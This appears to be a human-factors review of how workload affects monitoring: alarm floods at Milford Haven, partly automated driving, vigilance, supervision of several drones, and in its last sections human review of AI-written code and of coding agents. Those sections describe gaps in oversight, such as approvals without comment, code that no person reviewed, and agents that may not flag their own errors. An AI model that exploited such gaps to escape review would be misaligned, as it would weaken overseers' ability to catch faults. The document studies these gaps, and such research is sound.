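Operators tend to deal with faults one at a time. Moray and Rotenberg (1989), whose experiments Stanton reviews, found that people working on one fault would not act on another. Eye tracking showed that they had often looked at the second fault many times before acting on it. They most likely wanted to finish the first repair. Finishing first has a benefit, since people who interrupt a repair may forget where they were. But if each fault takes 4 minutes and an operator handles them in order, the sixth waits 20 minutes, even if it is the most dangerous. A researcher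 who measured only where the operator looked could miss this delay and conclude that the operator had monitored the fault well.

Designers disagree about whether operators should accept alarms in groups or individually. Operators who accept a group may miss an alarm within it. Accepting alarms individually can also lead them to miss some, because they may press the key repeatedly without reading when alarms arrive quickly. Reed and Kirwan (1991) described a system that could present up to 200 alarms and required operators to accept each one, which they considered manageable because accepting an alarm is simple. Stanton objects that this would keep operators from moving on to analysing the cause. At 2 seconds per alarm, accepting 200 would take nearly 7 minutes.

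On some panels, once the operator accepts an alarm and its light stops flashing, she may have no record of when it occurred or which alarms came before it. The order can help her distinguish the original fault from its consequences, so accepting alarms quickly may make the fault harder to investigate later.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and disturbed several processing units. The refinery shut down most of them but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours after the storm, an explosion injured 26 people.

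A control valve that should have let liquid out of one of the vessels was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in until it overflowed into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. The liquid filled a drum meant to catch it before it reached the flare, then entered a corroded pipe, which broke. The escaping hydrocarbons formed a cloud that ignited.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one about every 2.4 seconds. With so many alarms, they did not notice the one for the high liquid level in the flare drum. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each operator would have had less than 5 seconds to read, understand and respond to each one.

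The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK regulator, reports in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective and that the control-panel graphics did not provide the necessary overviews of the process. These problems made each other worse, because a crew without an overview has to assemble one from separate displays, and the alarms took up the time needed for this.

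An overview could have let operators compare the flows into and out of part of the plant. Suppose 100 tonnes of liquid per hour flow in and 60 flow out. Each figure may look acceptable on its own page, but together they show that 40 tonnes are accumulating every hour. This comparison would be especially useful if a valve were falsely shown as open, because the imbalance would give operators reason to doubt the indication.

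Besides the alarms and displays, HSE lists inadequate maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down as causes. A better alarm system might have helped the crew notice the overflow sooner, but it would not have repaired the pipe or opened the valve.

### When a crew can only react

The Milford Haven crew's monitoring in those last minutes looks like opportunistic or even scrambled control. But COCOM explains a change of mode by how the person sees the situation, and here the actual time was too short whatever the operators thought of it. A rough calculation can identify such cases:

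share of time left = 1 − (alarms per minute × minutes needed per alarm)

If each alarm takes a minute to handle, an operator who receives one every ten minutes has 90% of her time for planned checks and other work, while one who receives an alarm every minute has none. If the Milford Haven operators had shared their alarms equally, each would have received about 12.5 a minute, and even 5 seconds per alarm would have meant more than a minute of work every minute. More skill or diligence might have changed which alarms they read, but it would not have let them deal with every alarm and still plan their monitoring.

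If a crew has time to spare but still reacts only to alarms, there must be a different explanation. The crew may have slipped into the habit, or it may have sensibly put other urgent work first because the process is slow. Its employer may also have told it to operate by exception, or given it displays that make looking ahead too much work. So although the calculation can show that a crew had no choice, finding that it had spare time doesn't prove it was at fault.

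The judgement also depends on the period chosen for the calculation. During the five hours after the storm, people at the refinery could still have decided to shut the unit down. Continuing to run it let the liquid accumulate and helped create the conditions operators faced in the last 11 minutes. The Airbus crew that tried twice to land at Amsterdam similarly added to its own workload. But to recognise that the unit should stop, people at the refinery needed to know where the liquid was going, and the displays made that hard to see, so the design limited the crew's choices before the alarms became overwhelming.

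### Limits on alarms, and what they leave out

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The guide sets benchmarks for the average number of alarms each operator receives in steady operation. The last column below assumes that every alarm takes a minute to handle.

| Average alarm rate | Assessment in the guide | Share of the operator's time |
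|---|---|---|
| Less than one every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable | Under 10% |
| One every 5 minutes | Manageable | 20% |
| One every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding | 50% |
| More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable | More than 100% |

The guide classes fewer than 10 alarms in the first ten minutes after a major disturbance as manageable, 20 to 100 as hard to cope with, and more than 100 as excessive. At Milford Haven, the final rate was 250 alarms per ten minutes, or 125 for each operator.

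A plant needs both kinds of limit because floods can occur even when the average alarm rate is low. If two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes and none for the rest of the week, the weekly average would be one alarm every 37 minutes for the pair, well within the steady limit. Process Online's *Alarming discoveries* reports that many plants now keep their average rate low in normal operation, but that floods are often still a problem. According to the article, the international standard IEC 62682 and the American standard ISA 18.2 both treat alarm management as work that continues throughout a plant's life, and the third edition of EEMUA 191 also includes this approach.

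Removing alarms to meet a limit can also take away information that operators use. If they rely on minor signals to follow the process, as in Kortlandt and Kragt's study, they may know less about its state with fewer alarms unless other displays provide the same information. Stanton suggests that an alarm should show that there is a problem, but force the operator to deal with it only when it needs immediate action. Operators could then finish what they were doing before looking at less urgent problems.

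The argument that better alarms restore planned monitoring rests mostly on the reasoning that fewer alarms leave operators more time to look ahead. But operators may use that time for paperwork, and the alarm benchmarks don't measure how often they look ahead. A direct test would give crews the same plant disturbance with the original and improved alarms, and record which checks they made before anything prompted them.

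The closest experimental evidence concerns displays rather than alarms. In *Providing Operator Support During Monitoring for Unanticipated Events Through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues tested six two-person crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. Some displays were mimics, which picture the plant's pipes and equipment. Others were ecological displays, which also show the physical relationships the process must obey, such as the balance between what enters a vessel and what leaves it.

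The ecological displays made crews markedly better at monitoring for unanticipated events, but made no difference in other kinds of task. This is encouraging, because alarms help least with events that designers haven't foreseen. But Lau and colleagues compared how well crews performed, which doesn't show whether the crews looked ahead more often or understood more from each look.

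## Monitoring when there is little else to do

Having time may not be enough for strategic control, even when people have nothing to do except watch. In the gauge-monitoring experiments, people with no other task caught failures efficiently, but a fault occurred about every 40 seconds. Outside the laboratory, automation can run for weeks without failing.

Partly automated cars are a good test of how people monitor when they have little else to do, because the automation does most of the manual work and the driver must do all of the monitoring. In what the engineering body SAE International calls Level 2 automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes. The driver must still detect hazards, respond to them and take full responsibility for the drive, as Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) explain in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*

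### Brain responses during short drives

Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, tested whether attention drops during automated driving before fatigue could explain it. Twenty people with no experience of automated driving each completed six simulator drives of about five minutes each, three by hand and three with automation. They heard a tone every second and pressed a button whenever it was high-pitched, which was one time in five.

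Electrodes on the scalp recorded the P3, a brain wave that peaks 250 to 400 milliseconds after a tone. Its size is thought to reflect how much attention a person gives to interpreting a stimulus. The P3 was smaller with automation than without (p < 0.05), although it should have been larger if automation had freed attention for the tones. The drivers also rated automated driving as less mentally demanding, but they did not feel sleepier.

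Participants still classified more than 98% of the tones correctly in every condition, and their reaction times did not differ between conditions. The N1, an earlier brain wave linked to perception, did not change either. The experiment measured attention to the tones rather than to the road, so the smaller P3 could mean that supervising the car took more attention than driving it and left less for the tones. The lower ratings of mental demand count against this reading but don't rule it out.

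The AAA Foundation's on-road study, *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, supports the alternative. Drivers responded to a simple signal while driving, and the study treated slow or missed responses as a sign of high workload. When the system was new to them, workload by this measure was higher with Level 2 automation than without it, and the foundation suggests that drivers may have been paying more attention to the road. After six to eight weeks of use, attention under automation had dropped significantly on the simpler highway, though brain recordings showed no sign of lower engagement.

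One team took a weaker response to a side task to mean that drivers had less attention to give, while the other took it to mean that they were giving more of their attention to the road. To decide between these interpretations, researchers have to measure what drivers look at and how they handle hazards.

### Glances, phones and hazards

Drivers use some of the freed time for other things. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues followed 29 drivers for four weeks in cars with Volvo's Pilot Assist (*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, 2025). In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be handling something distracting, or to have both hands off the wheel, with the system on than when driving manually. Two of the three groups got worse between the first half of the trial and the second, while the third was often distracted from the start.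 IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) gives checking phones and eating as examples, but it may describe the same trial.

Looking away from the road for longer when automation is helping may sometimes be sensible. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) compares a model of how drivers would best divide their attention with a year of data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. Drivers' glances inside the car were longer when steering assistance was on and shorter at higher speeds, and the model predicted both effects. A two-second look at a touchscreen is less risky when the car keeps itself in its lane. But steering assistance doesn't make a pedestrian less likely to step out, so a glance that is safe for lane-keeping may be too long for other hazards.

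Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, presented such hazards to 48 drivers in a simulator. Each driver made four drives of about nine minutes through a town, two manually and two with their hands off the wheel while the car drove. They met a hazard about once a minute, and half of the hazards developed into a real danger, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. The researchers told drivers that the automation could not detect hazards.

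Eye tracking showed that drivers looked at five of the six types of hazard equally early in both modes. They looked at the sixth, a pedestrian who stopped at the kerb, earlier with automation, though the researchers suspect this was due to chance. Drivers' responses differed much more between modes. For hazards that became dangerous, the table gives the average time in seconds from that moment to the driver's first braking or steering response. A negative number means the driver responded before the hazard became dangerous.

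| Hazard | Manual driving | Automated driving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | −0.58 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Oncoming car turning across | −1.64 | −0.59 | 1.05 |

At 30 miles per hour, a car travels another 13 metres during a delay of 0.97 seconds. The drivers saw the hazards in good time, so their monitoring was not reactive, but they were slower to act on what they saw. This resembles opportunistic control, although the drivers were not short of time, which is the usual explanation for it.

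Waiting can also be reasonable when half of the hazards never develop into a danger and any response switches the automation off. Part of the delay may come from having to put a hand back on the wheel. Any steering movement of more than 2 degrees counted as a response, so small corrections to stay in lane could have made manual drivers seem quicker, although the researchers chose the threshold to suit both modes.

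Nine minutes is too short to reveal a slow decline. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which people pressed a button when they saw a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall, participants did about as well with automation as without it, but their performance fell more steeply over the drive when the car was automated.

### A failure after two hours of good service

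In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) gave drivers longer to get used to a system. Forty-five people each made five 25-minute simulator drives on separate days, with a phone holder and a tablet for quizzes and videos within reach. For 22 of them, the automation handled everything until the last drive. Five times per drive, the other 23 received an alert that the system could not handle the situation and that they should take over.

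Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed to slow down for a 10 km/h sign and a construction barricade 50 metres beyond it. The display still showed the automation as active, and there was no warning. Drivers had nearly six seconds to react after passing the sign.

| Response to the failure | No announced limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
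| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had encountered announced limits reacted faster than the group without limits (p = 0.039). Both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time, and this did not change significantly over the five drives. This may be because the car sounded a warning if a driver looked away for 5 seconds at a time or for 10 seconds in any 30. Within those rules, single glances away seemed to grow longer over the drives in the group without limits, though the researchers did not test this trend.

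Total time with eyes off the road also includes looks at the instrument panel, even though the panel shows whether the automation is active. Drivers who had experienced the automation's limits looked at the panel more because they were checking the automation more often. A study that recorded only total time off the road would not have shown this.

### Drifting away and getting tired

People who monitor badly when they have little to do may have disengaged from the task, or they may be losing alertness after a long watch. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate the two. Twelve people watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes. Whenever the autopilot made a large change to speed, altitude, heading or flaps, they had to judge whether it went in the same direction as the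 last one. The wait between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers assumed that long waits cause disengagement and that time spent on the task reduces vigilance.

They analysed eye movements in the four seconds before each change, when nothing on the screen needed attention. The percentages below follow from the slopes they estimated.

| Measure | Longest wait compared with shortest | Last block of trials compared with first |
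|---|---|---|
| Rapid eye movements (saccades) | 10% fewer | No clear change |
| Fixations | 9% fewer | No clear change |
| Total time in fixations | 3% longer | 6% shorter |
| Blinks | 17% fewer | 64% more |
| Length of blinks | No clear change | 22% longer |

After a long wait, people looked around less and held their gaze in one place for longer. Late in the session they blinked more often and for longer, but moved their eyes roughly as often as at the start. A system that detects drowsiness from blinks may therefore classify people as alert when they are disengaged but not drowsy.

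Responses were about a quarter of a second slower after the longest wait than after the shortest, but did not slow down over the session. Participants may have disengaged during long waits, or they may have had trouble remembering the direction of the previous change, which they had to do for up to a minute and a half. Trouble remembering would not explain why they moved their eyes less. Missed changes matter more for safety than a quarter-second delay, but the analysis left out the roughly 10% of changes that drew no response, so it doesn't show whether people missed more of them after long waits.

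The differences are also too small to identify a disengaged person reliably. A program that used eye movements to predict whether the next response would be fast or slow was right 56% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing.

A more direct way to learn whether people's minds have wandered is to ask them. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, had 16 people supervise an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles, in two 50-minute sessions. About every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about what they had been thinking. Thoughts unrelated to the task made up 30% of the answers in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten.

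During such thoughts, people's pupils were smaller and they blinked more, but their eye movements and fixations did not change. This is closer to Ficarella and colleagues' pattern for falling vigilance than to their pattern for disengagement, even though mind wandering is usually considered a form of disengagement. The two patterns may be less distinct than the 2026 paper's title suggests, or people's minds may wander in more than one way.

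The drone experiment also did not show that mind wandering made people miss the autopilot's errors. Participants caught roughly nine in ten. Few of the questions came soon after an error, and in those cases participants had always caught it. An orange circle also marked an approaching collision, which could draw back the attention of anyone whose mind had wandered.

The clearest evidence that people don't necessarily use spare time to plan comes from pilots. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a simulator study by Casner and Schooler of pilots approaching an airport. When automation was high and the pilots had no need to interact with it, their minds wandered more. They had time to plan the rest of the flight but tended to think about unrelated things.

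### Whether attention itself shrinks

In 2002, Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in their malleable attentional resources theory that a person's attentional capacity temporarily shrinks when a task demands little. In most other theories, capacity is fixed, so an easier task leaves more attention to spare. If Young and Stanton are right, a driver whose car does most of the driving would have less attention for everything, and could struggle with a sudden problem that an active driver would handle easily.

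Young and Stanton's evidence came from a second task that drivers did while the car took over varying amounts of the driving. Solís-Marcos and colleagues explain that drivers did no worse at this task under automation, but looked at it for longer for each correct answer. Suppose a driver gives 30 correct answers in 60 seconds of looking when steering by hand, and 30 in 90 seconds when the car steers. The rate falls from one answer every 2 seconds of looking to one every 3. Young and Stanton took such a fall as a sign of reduced capacity.

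However, drivers who don't have to steer can take longer over each answer because they don't need to look back at the road so quickly. In the Mercedes-Benz data, drivers did take longer glances when the car helped to steer. The same fall could therefore occur with no change in capacity.

The P3 result fits both the theory and the simpler idea that people put in less effort when less is required. Solís-Marcos and colleagues accept that they can't tell the two apart. Boredom, trust and the rarity of failures could also reduce monitoring, and each explanation predicts something different.

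| Explanation | Why people monitor less | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking capacity | They have less attention to give | They do badly for a while after demand rises, even when well paid to do well |
| Boredom or low effort | They have the attention but don't spend it on a dull task | A reward, or a more interesting task that is just as easy, restores monitoring at once |
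| Trust | They believe the automation will cope | Telling them about its faults makes them check more, with the task unchanged |
| Rarity of failure | A check almost never finds anything | More frequent failures make them check more, even if their trust stays the same |

The capacity theory alone can't easily explain changes over weeks. The automation was about as undemanding for the AAA Foundation's drivers in the first session as after six weeks, but their attention declined only with experience. Learning, trust or boredom would explain that decline more easily. The theory better explains losses in the first five minutes, before people have had much time to get bored or learn to trust the system.

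Gouraud and colleagues tested the role of trust by making the drone's autopilot wrong in 40% of cases in one session and 7% in the other. People trusted the better autopilot more (3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale), but their minds wandered off the task about as often with both. The researchers suggest that people may disengage because automation weakens their feeling of being in control. The result is evidence against trust as the cause of mind wandering, at least in beginners. It is weaker evidence about the effect of rare errors, since even the better autopilot made five errors in 50 minutes, far more than a car or an airliner would.

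In the Munich simulator studies, drivers who had met announced limits trusted the system less and reacted faster when it failed, but lower trust may not explain the faster reactions. This group already trusted the system less before the first drive, when nobody had met a limit. The two groups also came from separate studies run several months apart, and people were not assigned to them at random. The limits themselves could have affected reactions in other ways, because they made it less rare for the system to be unable to cope and gave drivers something to do five times per drive.

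The right remedy depends on the explanation. If capacity shrinks, designers should leave drivers some of the steering, but if trust is the problem, clear warnings about what the car can't do may be enough. Cabrall and colleagues surveyed influential research on keeping supervisors attentive and found that around 70% or more of the studies suggested supporting the person's understanding or using information about the surroundings. Fewer than about 5% suggested avoiding the supervisory role altogether, which is the only remedy that would work under either explanation.

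### Time is not enough

Planned monitoring takes time, which the Milford Haven operators lacked during their flood of alarms. The pilots whose minds wandered had time but still didn't plan. For COCOM, this suggests that available time is necessary for strategic control but not sufficient. The model allows for this because it describes how people choose their next action, not whether they care to choose one. But a person who thinks about dinner while the autopilot flies doesn't fit any of the four modes well, because she isn't planning, following a routine, reacting to events or panicking.

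There is only weak evidence that monitoring first improves and then worsens as workload rises. The evidence that it worsens at high workload comes mainly from studies of flying, air traffic control and laboratory tasks, while the evidence that it is poor at low workload comes mainly from driving studies, which used different measures. Comparisons between manual and automated driving also change the person's role as well as the workload. Ficarella and colleagues kept the role the same, but they tested only twelve people and never made them busy.

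Several results contradict a simple curve relating workload to monitoring. People with only gauges to watch did well, drivers in the AAA Foundation's study seemed to attend more when automation was new, and Lee and colleagues' drivers spotted hazards as early as they did when driving by hand. Poor monitoring at low workload seems to depend on how long the watch lasts, how familiar the system is and how rarely anything happens. If so, two people with equally low workload could monitor very differently.

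A long watch also may not belong at the low end of the graph. Solís-Marcos and colleagues cite several studies in which people rated vigilance tasks as mentally demanding, although they had almost nothing to do. In such tasks, taskload is low but workload is high, so a lapse after an hour of watching an empty screen could be due to overload. To find the shape of the curve, researchers would have to hold the automation and its failure rate constant, vary the other work from none to too much, and measure both workload and checks over hours rather than minutes.

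## People who supervise several drones or AI agents

A driver in a partly automated car often has nothing useful to do between hazards. An operator who supervises several machines can work on the others when one doesn't need attention. But each additional machine leaves her less time to check machines that haven't sent her an alert or request.

### Sharing one person's time

Suppose that each machine runs alone for N minutes and then needs I minutes of attention. It takes up I minutes out of every N + I, so k machines keep the operator busy for this share of the time:

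kI/(N + I)

If N is 9 and I is 1, each machine takes 10% of the supervisor's time. Six machines leave her 40% for unprompted checks, but ten leave no time, so her monitoring is purely reactive, as it was for the Milford Haven operators during their flood of alarms. Any unprompted check would keep another machine waiting.

Checks become rare well before that point. If a check takes 20 seconds, an operator with six machines can check each one every 5 minutes. With nine machines, she has one spare minute in ten and can check each one only every 30 minutes.

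Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a similar formula that researchers had proposed for ground robots:

fan-out = N/I + 1

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can control effectively, is ten in this example. N is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below a set threshold, and I is how long the person needs to bring its performance back up.

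Both formulas assume that machines never need help at the same time. The table shows what happens when they do, using a standard queueing model. Running times average 9 minutes and attention times average 1 minute, and both vary randomly (with exponential distributions).

| Machines | Busy share if requests never overlap | Busy share with random requests | Average wait before the operator is free |
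|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 29% | 13 seconds |
| 6 | 60% | 56% | 43 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 71% | 75 seconds |
| 10 | 100% | 83% | 121 seconds |

Ten machines no longer fill all of the operator's time because a machine makes no new requests while it waits. The 17% of her time that is left comes in gaps she can't predict, and it doesn't make up for the delay, since each machine now waits two minutes for one minute of attention.

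Performance may suffer even when the operator still has spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By the simple formula, the operator in the example would pass that level with more than seven machines.

### Delays in noticing a problem

The queueing model assumes that the operator knows at once when a machine needs her. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three reasons a drone may wait. The operator may be working out what to do about it, which is part of I. The drone may be in a queue while she deals with another one. Or she may have lost situation awareness and not realised that anything is wrong, which can last from seconds to minutes.

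They add the queueing and noticing delays, W, to the time each interaction takes:

fan-out = N/(I + W) + 1

In the example, an average delay of 40 seconds is enough to reduce the fan-out from 10 to 6.4.

To estimate these delays, Cummings and Mitchell simulated a mission to destroy air defences in which one person supervised four drones. The drones started with planned routes and targets. The operator followed their progress, changed plans when something unexpected happened and, in some versions, gave the commands to arm and fire. Including the delays lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators noticed problems late. Noticing problems late still lowered capacity by 36% in a highly automated version that operators managed by exception.

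Automation can therefore shorten the queue while the operator is still slow to notice problems. But the number of drones was always four, so the capacities were calculated from the formula rather than measured by giving people more drones. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many drones someone could control, not a prediction.

A single value for W also can't show whether noticing takes longer when the operator is busier. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, tested this with 74 people who supervised a mixed team of simulated vehicles. They used the share of time the operator was busy as a stand-in for workload, and measured how long vehicles waited because the operator was slow to switch attention to them. Busier operators left vehicles waiting significantly longer. When they added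 this relation to a computer model of the task, the model reproduced their data more accurately and made better predictions for other teams of vehicles.

A designer who assumes a constant delay in noticing problems can underestimate how much time is lost when an operator supervises more machines. Suppose an operator takes 10 seconds to notice a problem when supervising three machines and 60 seconds when supervising seven. If each machine has one problem in a given period, the total delay is 30 seconds for three machines and 420 seconds for seven. With a constant 10-second delay, the designer would expect a total of only 70 seconds for seven machines.

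This is some of the most direct evidence that people monitor more slowly as their work builds up, because the outcome measured is the delay itself. But slow monitoring may also add to the workload, since an operator who notices a fault late may have a bigger fault to repair. Donmez and colleagues attribute the delays to inefficient attention, but an operator may also have a good reason to delay, such as dealing with a dangerous problem before a harmless one.

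### When experimenters add more vehicles

In an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight, with new targets arriving every two or four minutes. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, reports that performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both arrival rates. Since the experimenters set the number of missiles, the drop can't be due to operators creating their own load.

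The operators may have kept up for a while by lowering their goals, as Sperandio's air traffic controllers did. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) reports that participants under time pressure often redirected a missile that was good enough rather than the best one. This would explain why performance showed little sign of trouble at 12 missiles but dropped clearly at 16. However, the results describe how well people chose missiles and understood the situation, not how often they checked each missile.

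The number of machines one person can supervise varies, so neither 12 nor 16 is a general limit. Cummings and Mitchell list simulations in which one person controlled from one to twelve aircraft, and Chen and colleagues write that people can usually supervise fewer vehicles when each needs more manual control. Outside the laboratory, a single vehicle, such as the Predator drone, typically needed several operators, according to *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Hooey, Kaber and colleagues, 2017).

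How a machine involves its operator also affects how much she has to monitor. Under management by consent, the machine waits for her approval before it acts, while under management by exception it acts unless she stops it. The Patriot missile system has both modes. Cummings and colleagues report that in the exception mode, operators had about 15 seconds to veto a launch, which was too little time to rule out a false target or a friendly aircraft. In spring 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft, and the researchers trace the system's friendly-fire incidents partly to the exception mode.

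Supervising several machines without alerts is especially hard when the veto period is short. An operator who looks at ten machines for 6 seconds each takes a minute to check them all. If one of them announces an action on its own screen and allows 15 seconds for a veto, she has a one in four chance of looking at it in time. With management by consent, she would miss nothing, but the machines would spend much of their time waiting for her.

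### Reviewing code that AI has written

Software companies face a similar choice when AI tools write code faster than people can read it. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can review and approve before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of requests they completed.

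By the end of the study, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had about doubled. The share of requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

The total amount of human review grew, which these percentages don't show. The table applies them to 100 requests before the increase and 310 after it, and assumes that all the figures have the same starting point.

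| What human reviewers did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commented on the request | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment, and He and colleagues found the same pattern in individual reviewers' records. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

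This is clear evidence that each item gets less review, but not that the review is worse. Review gets worse if people miss faults they would once have caught in the changes they examine. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have barely looked. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what faults the code contained.

He and colleagues looked for indirect signs of more faults. The share of requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code base. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. Counting reversals has a further weakness as a test of monitoring, because people reverse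 a change only after someone notices that it was bad. If people check changes less closely, reversals could fall while faults accumulate.

The load on reviewers rose during the study, but nobody varied it experimentally. AI review spread in the same months, and late in the study the company began to route some requests through AI review and automatic approval. Human reviews could therefore have fallen because reviewers were overloaded, because they believed the AI tool had already done the job, or because managers decided that people didn't need to see some changes. In the last case, reviewers might have monitored as carefully as before.

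One comparison suggests that reviewers did not simply trust AI-written code. Among requests by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the mandate, they drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion. Human review became less common across the company, but it was not noticeably less common for AI-written requests than for others. The AI-labelled changes may have differed in difficulty from the rest, so the comparison doesn't show how reviewers would treat identical code from a person and a machine.

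The waiting times are consistent with careful review having reached its capacity. Before the surge in volume, the slowest tenth of completed requests that received a human comment took at least 63 hours. This figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Delays across all requests also peaked and then fell, because more requests skipped careful review.

Whether this trade-off was sensible depends on which faults the AI reviewer catches and which changes no human read. If those changes were mostly corrections to documentation, the company lost little. If they included changes to billing or to who can access customer records, a few missed faults could do more harm than the saved reviewing time was worth. The overall percentages don't distinguish these cases.

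### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Besides reviewing finished code, programmers can supervise an AI agent as it edits files and runs commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asked for approval before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent at any time.

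| Measure | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. In the approval data, newer users had fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users had about 750. In the interruption data, newer users had about 10 sessions.

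Anthropic suggests that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This resembles a move from management by consent to management by exception. Anthropic interprets these users' higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still interrupted only about 9% of turns.

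The rise in interruptions could occur without any increase in monitoring. Suppose all users see a reason to stop the agent in 9% of turns. New users might refuse an action at the approval prompt in 4% of turns and interrupt in the other 5%. Experienced users who have turned off the prompts would have to interrupt in all 9%, even though they noticed no more problems than new users did.

Users interrupt agents for several reasons, not only because they caught a mistake. In 32% of cases, they interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Others already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted. Anthropic used Claude to sort the interruptions into these categories.

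Anthropic didn't measure workload in this study, so the figures can't show whether busy people monitor less. Trust grows along with experience, and experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start but not changed the default setting until later. People who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who give up after ten, so the comparison doesn't necessarily show how any one person changed.

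Anthropic's data on other companies' agents come closer to showing an effect of taskload. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic points out that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. At 10 seconds per approval, approving 10 steps takes less than 2 minutes, while approving 500 takes over 80. But nobody assigned people to simple or complex tasks, and experienced users may have taken on more of the complex ones.

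Agents that run for longer don't necessarily free their supervisors as longer-running drones would, because they may also produce more work to check. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, although the median stayed at around 45 seconds. A user who needs 15 seconds to respond after each 45-second turn could keep at most four agents busy. If an agent works alone for 90 minutes instead of 9, it may write ten times as much code. If reading that code takes 10 minutes instead of 1, the fan-out formula still gives ten agents per person. The user can supervise more only by reading a smaller share of what each agent produces, or if the work becomes quicker to check.

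Supervisors can also rely on the agent to tell them when it needs help. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Like alarms, these questions don't help when the agent is wrong but has no sign of it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

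A high approval rate alone can't establish that review is careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. It suggests that approval can become a habit, but accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 3 in every 100 requests deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Someone who refused 3% at random would have the same approval rate but stop only 3% of the bad requests.

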